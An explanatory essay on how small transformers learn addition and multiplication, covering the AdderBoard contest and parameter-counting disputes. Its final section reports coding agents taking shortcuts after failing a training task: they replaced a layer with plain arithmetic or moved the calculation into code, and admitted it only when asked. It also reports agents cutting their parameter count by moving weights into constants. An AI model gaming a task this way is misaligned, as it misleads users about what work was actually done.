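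*ĉₖ* = Σ *aᵢbⱼ* (over all *i*+*j*=*k*) + the carry from column *k*−1.

The digit to write is the remainder when *ĉₖ* is divided by 10, and the whole-number quotient is the next carry. In a product of two four-digit numbers, the fourth column from the right adds four products, and its incoming carry depends on six more. That carry can reach 26, whereas in the addition of two numbers it is always 0 or 1.

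The failed models' errors fit this account. The models quickly learned the first digit and the last two digits of the answer, and eventually the third from the right, but never the four in the middle. Bai and colleagues call this difficulty a long-range dependency, because the information for one digit is scattered across the text. When they changed single digits in the question, some changes that should have affected the failed model's middle digits did not.

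The same small network could learn the task with different training. In one method, each example initially included the full working, and the researchers deleted eight tokens of it after every pass through the data. By the end, the model answered directly and got all 1,000 test products right. Its first layer computed products of digit pairs and stored them at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer collected the ones needed. The other method was the running-sum objective described earlier, with *ĉₖ* as the running sum.

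Both fixes suggest that the problem was in the training rather than the network, but they are weaker evidence that distance in the text was the obstacle. Each gives the model the intermediate results, which would help whether the difficulty was distance or the number of things to combine. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the running-sum objective is specific to this task. Their claim that scale does not help is doubtful, since they cite a two-billion-parameter model that reached 95% after fine-tuning.

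*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) rejects the diagnosis, arguing that the long distances come from writing a two-dimensional calculation on one line. If the products of digit pairs are laid out in a grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. This is a fair point about multiplication, but a language model has to read the line of text it receives. The grid, like the shared position labels for addition, was also designed by someone who knew the method.

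Readers could easily mistake the study for a finding about the best released models. The multiplication checks described earlier contradict the claim in UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* that "even state-of-the-art systems fail" at four-digit multiplication, although Bai and colleagues note that some commercial models may be using tools. However, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-rithmetic* that all the frontier models they tested became much less accurate at addition as the numbers grew longer.

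Lee and colleagues think their self-training loop could extend to multiplication without written steps if the model first learned to drop the steps gradually, as in the Chicago experiment. That method came from earlier work by Yuntian Deng, who tested o1 on multiplying long numbers and co-authored the Chicago study.

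## The contest to build the smallest transformer that adds

The NanoGPT model that Lee and colleagues taught to add in 2023 had about 10.6 million parameters, far more than addition needs. In February 2026, Papailiopoulos ran a test he called "Addition Under Pressure" to find out how few would do. He gave the same prompt to two coding agents, language models that write and run programs on their own. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each had to train the smallest possible transformer that adds two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code's model had 6,080 parameters, and Codex's had 1,644.

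According to Data Party THU's *How Small Can a Transformer Get?*, the agents had to train an ordinary autoregressive transformer from scratch and test it on at least 10,000 new sums. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. The agents could choose how to turn the numbers into tokens, as long as fixed code did the conversion and the input did not contain the answer. They also had to submit a log of everything they tried.

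According to Papailiopoulos, Claude Code tried a generic two-layer design at a range of sizes and found that performance changed suddenly when the model used 16 numbers to represent each token. Its final model got every test sum right. Codex used one layer and made each pair of digits a single token. Its model scored 99.04%, barely enough to pass. Data Party THU's description suggests that each token combined a digit from one number with the matching digit from the other. If so, the digits were already lined up by column, and the network had less to do. Each agent had only one run, so the results are weak evidence about which is better.

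### The rules of AdderBoard

Papailiopoulos then opened the problem to everyone as AdderBoard. An entry must be an autoregressive model with at least one self-attention layer. It must add whole numbers from 0 to 9,999,999,999 and get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. The code around the model can't pair up digits, keep track of a carry or do anything else specific to addition. Papailiopoulos suggests counting an entry as legitimate if the same code could do a different task with different weights.

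A commenter in *Smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers* (2026), a Hacker News thread about the contest, wondered why the organizers didn't write this code themselves. Paradigm does so in its own version of the contest. Its program runs the model, and entrants supply only the model and the conversion to and from tokens.

The rules include the random seed for the test sums, so anyone can generate them in advance. This matters little for the smallest entries, which couldn't memorize the answers. The answers to 10,000 sums contain over 300,000 bits of information, while 62 ordinary 32-bit parameters can store about 2,000.

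The 99% threshold is a bigger weakness. Ziming Liu, in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* (2026), proposed computing each digit from its own column and the two before it. Liu expected this to score 99.5% and admitted it was "somewhat hacking the 99% target." That figure seems to be for individual digits, but AdderBoard counts whole sums, and the shortcut would get only about 96% of those right. Looking back one more column would raise this to about 99.7%, so a model could qualify without handling long carry chains. The leading entries don't seem to rely on this, since the ten smallest hand-coded models and the five smallest trained ones all scored 100% in April 2026.

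### A five-parameter adder, step by step

The smallest hand-coded entry so far has five parameters. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes how an AI agent designed it and set its weights in October 2026.

The input lists each number's digits in reverse order, followed by a zero. Position labels repeat every 11 places, so the two units digits share a label, the two tens digits share the next one, and so on. Each digit of the answer also gets its column's label. Using these labels, one attention head reads the pair of digits in the column the model is about to fill. Another head reads the pair in the previous column and the answer digit the model just wrote there.

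To find out whether there is a carry, the model subtracts the digit it has just written from the sum of the pair above it. If *s* is that sum and *o* is the written digit, then

*s* − *o* = 10 × (carry out of the column) − (carry into the column).

The difference is therefore 9 or 10 if the column produced a carry, and 0 or −1 if it didn't. A steep threshold between these values turns the difference into a carry of 1 or 0. The model then adds the current pair and the carry as steps around a dial with ten positions, where 10 is the same place as 0, and writes the digit where it ends up.

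This is how it adds 555 and 445:

| Column | Previous pair minus written digit | Carry | Current pair plus carry | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | No previous column | 0 | 5+5+0 = 10 | 0 |
| Tens | 10−0 = 10 | 1 | 5+4+1 = 10 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 9−0 = 9 | 1 | 5+4+1 = 10 | 0 |
| Thousands | 9−0 = 9 | 1 | 0+0+1 = 1 | 1 |
| Ten thousands | 0−1 = −1 | 0 | 0+0+0 = 0 | 0 |

Read from the bottom up, the written digits are 01000, or 1000. The neighbouring-column shortcut described earlier fails on this sum. This model can handle a carry chain of any length by looking back only one column, because the digit written there shows whether that column received a carry.

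The five parameters are the spacing of the dial, the sharpness of the attention, the steepness and position of the threshold, and a factor of 2 that turns the average of the current pair into a sum. Attention does most of the adding here, though Papailiopoulos assigns it to the feed-forward layers.

Liu had suggested that a recurrent network, which keeps a small memory from one step to the next, could probably add with fewer than ten parameters. It would need roughly one neuron for the current digit and one for the carry. AdderBoard requires self-attention, so it excludes such networks, along with Liu's own 181-parameter trained model, which uses short convolutions (weighted sums over neighbouring positions) instead. But Ganesan's transformer also adds with fewer than ten parameters, because it uses the digit it has just written as its memory.

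Alex Litzenberger's 36-parameter entry, described in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* (2026), took a different approach. The model holds the whole sum as one number, using attention weights that shrink tenfold from each digit to the next. It then writes the largest digit that fits, subtracts its value and moves on to the next place, so it can start with the leading digit and never has to carry. However, the number has to be accurate to 11 digits. 32-bit arithmetic is accurate to about seven, so Litzenberger used 64-bit.

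One Hacker News commenter felt that this use of floating-point arithmetic was cheating in what should be an exercise in manipulating symbols. AdderBoard's rules don't limit precision, and Papailiopoulos lists the entry with a note that it uses 64-bit numbers.

### The records and what counts as a parameter

At the end of February 2026, the records were 36 parameters for hand-coded models and 311 for trained ones. By April, AdderBoard's smallest entries had 10 parameters if hand-coded and 62 if trained. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev and Claude, 2026), dated March, describes a trained model with 57 parameters that got all 10,010 test problems right, but the April list has only an earlier 67-parameter version. Claude, Anthropic's language model, is a listed co-author. Ganesan submitted the five-parameter model in October.

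These parameter counts depend heavily on the counting rules. AdderBoard counts a value once, however many times the model uses it, and leaves out fixed position labels. The repeat length of 11 in Ganesan's model therefore isn't counted, although the design wouldn't work without it.

Litzenberger writes that what counts as a parameter is "obviously opinion." The 36-parameter model has 95 if one counts every nonzero weight. Litzenberger's code, *TinyAdder*, also includes a nine-parameter version, described there as "pushing the rules" because it reuses values so heavily.

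In the session after the five-parameter result, Ganesan's agents "reached one parameter" in two and a half minutes by moving four of the weights into the program as constants. Under a stricter count, which included constants that act as weights, the total was still five. Ganesan puts the previous hand-coded record at 10 under strict counting, or 6 if a disputed entry is counted.

Paradigm's contest counts frozen parameters and most other stored values, so its scores aren't comparable with AdderBoard's. I wouldn't read much into the difference between five parameters and nine, but the drop from thousands to a few dozen is too large for counting rules to explain.

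### What a transformer can represent and what training finds

A hand-coded entry proves that some set of weights makes a transformer add correctly. Training has to find such weights from a random start, usually through many small changes that each reduce the error. The right weights may exist even if no series of such changes leads to them.

The threshold in Ganesan's model, for example, is so steep that its output is almost constant except right at the cutoff. A small change to a weight therefore makes almost no difference to the carry, which gives gradient descent little information about how to adjust the weight. Litzenberger also doubted that training could feasibly find the 36-parameter design, because its very large output scores would probably make training unstable and because almost nobody trains in 64-bit arithmetic.

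Zarechnev and Claude call this difference the "discoverability gap." They compared their 57-parameter model with hand-coded models of 36 to 40 parameters and concluded that the gap had narrowed to a factor of 1.43. The gap soon widened again, and their model has nearly six times as many parameters as April's hand-coded record and over 11 times as many as October's. The ratio is only a rough measure of how many more parameters a model needs when it learns addition through training, since the trained and hand-coded models have different designs.

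Their model took about five minutes to train on one GPU. At first it got many individual digits right but almost no complete sums. Then, within a few thousand steps, its accuracy on complete sums rose to over 90%. They attribute much of their progress to the choice of training examples. Early in training, 80% of the sums involved heavy carrying, and this share then fell steadily to zero.

With this method, all three training runs of a 74-parameter model succeeded, compared with about one in ten runs of a 75-parameter model under the old method. Zarechnev and Claude describe this as a 100% success rate, but three runs are too few to rule out a true rate as low as 30%.

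The smallest trained models show that their parameter counts are enough to learn addition, but failed attempts with smaller models don't prove that fewer parameters can't work. Several researchers saw accuracy fall sharply below about 800 parameters, yet later entries were far smaller. Data Party THU reports that a 491-parameter model with fixed position labels failed in all 56 training runs, but Zarechnev and Claude's much smaller model learned to add with fixed labels.

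Their model also had a good deal of help from its design, which the researchers based on what they knew about successful adders. They required the ten digits to be evenly spaced on a circle, and they fixed the position labels at values close to those that an earlier, larger model had learned. Training found the remaining 57 numbers.

### Longer numbers and larger models

A Hacker News commenter, kstrauser, asked what the models do with 9-digit and 11-digit numbers. The test includes 9-digit numbers, because about 19% of its random sums have a number with fewer than ten digits, but the rules don't cover 11-digit numbers. Another commenter reported that the 311-parameter model answered 96913456789 for 12345678900+1. Ganesan's design would also fail on 11-digit numbers unless someone changed how often its labels repeat. A perfect score on AdderBoard is therefore not evidence that a model can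 add longer numbers.

The contest also doesn't show how large chatbots add. Its entries only do addition, and they usually receive one digit per token in fixed positions. A large model has to read numbers in ordinary text and use the same weights for many other tasks. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes an "addition module" in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters. The model uses the same mechanism to answer questions about months and days.

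*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that large models represent numbers on a helix and combine them rather like angles on a clock, which resembles the dial in Ganesan's model. But Ganesan's agent built the dial in deliberately, so the resemblance doesn't show that small and large models arrive at the same method. The contest does make it implausible that large models get long sums wrong because they have too few parameters.

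### What the contest shows about coding agents

In April, the seven smallest trained entries on AdderBoard all credited AI tools, while none of the six smallest hand-coded ones did. Litzenberger had tried Claude Code for debugging and didn't recall it fixing any bugs. The tool kept "correcting" things that were odd on purpose. In October, Ganesan's agent, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, designed the five-parameter adder in one eight-minute run that cost $1.05.

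Ganesan writes that the agent worked from the task rules alone. But several entries on AdderBoard's April list already used position labels that repeat every 11 places, so the idea may have been in the underlying model's training data.

Agents also tend to look for ways around hard problems. In *Can You Train a Computer?* (2026), Papailiopoulos describes again giving Claude Code and Codex the same prompt, this time for a transformer that runs programs in a one-instruction language. His group had set the weights of such a transformer by hand in 2023, but a student's attempt to train one had failed. Both agents tried training, failed, then took shortcuts. Codex put parts of the calculation into ordinary code, and Claude Code replaced a layer of the network with plain arithmetic. Both admitted this when he asked.

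Papailiopoulos then guided Claude Code closely and suggested a smaller vocabulary, which he considers arguably the most important reason the training worked. The resulting 4.9-million-parameter model was correct on more than 99.5% of about 800 runs of unfamiliar programs. He mostly told Codex to try harder, and it didn't succeed. He writes that as a reviewer he would reject the comparison of the two agents as confounded.

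These episodes suggest that agents are good at finding small designs when a program can check the result, if someone makes sure the program checks the right thing. Ganesan's agents disclosed the one-parameter trick when asked about risks for reviewers, so asking agents directly about shortcuts seems worthwhile. Papailiopoulos sees speed as the main benefit, writing that "the distance between a question and a first answer just got very small" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

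Harbor, a platform for testing agents, also lists a version of the task by Papailiopoulos, Bloom and colleagues, in which an agent must train a transformer to do multi-digit addition with high accuracy. The listing includes no results, so it doesn't yet provide the repeated runs needed to compare Claude Code and Codex.
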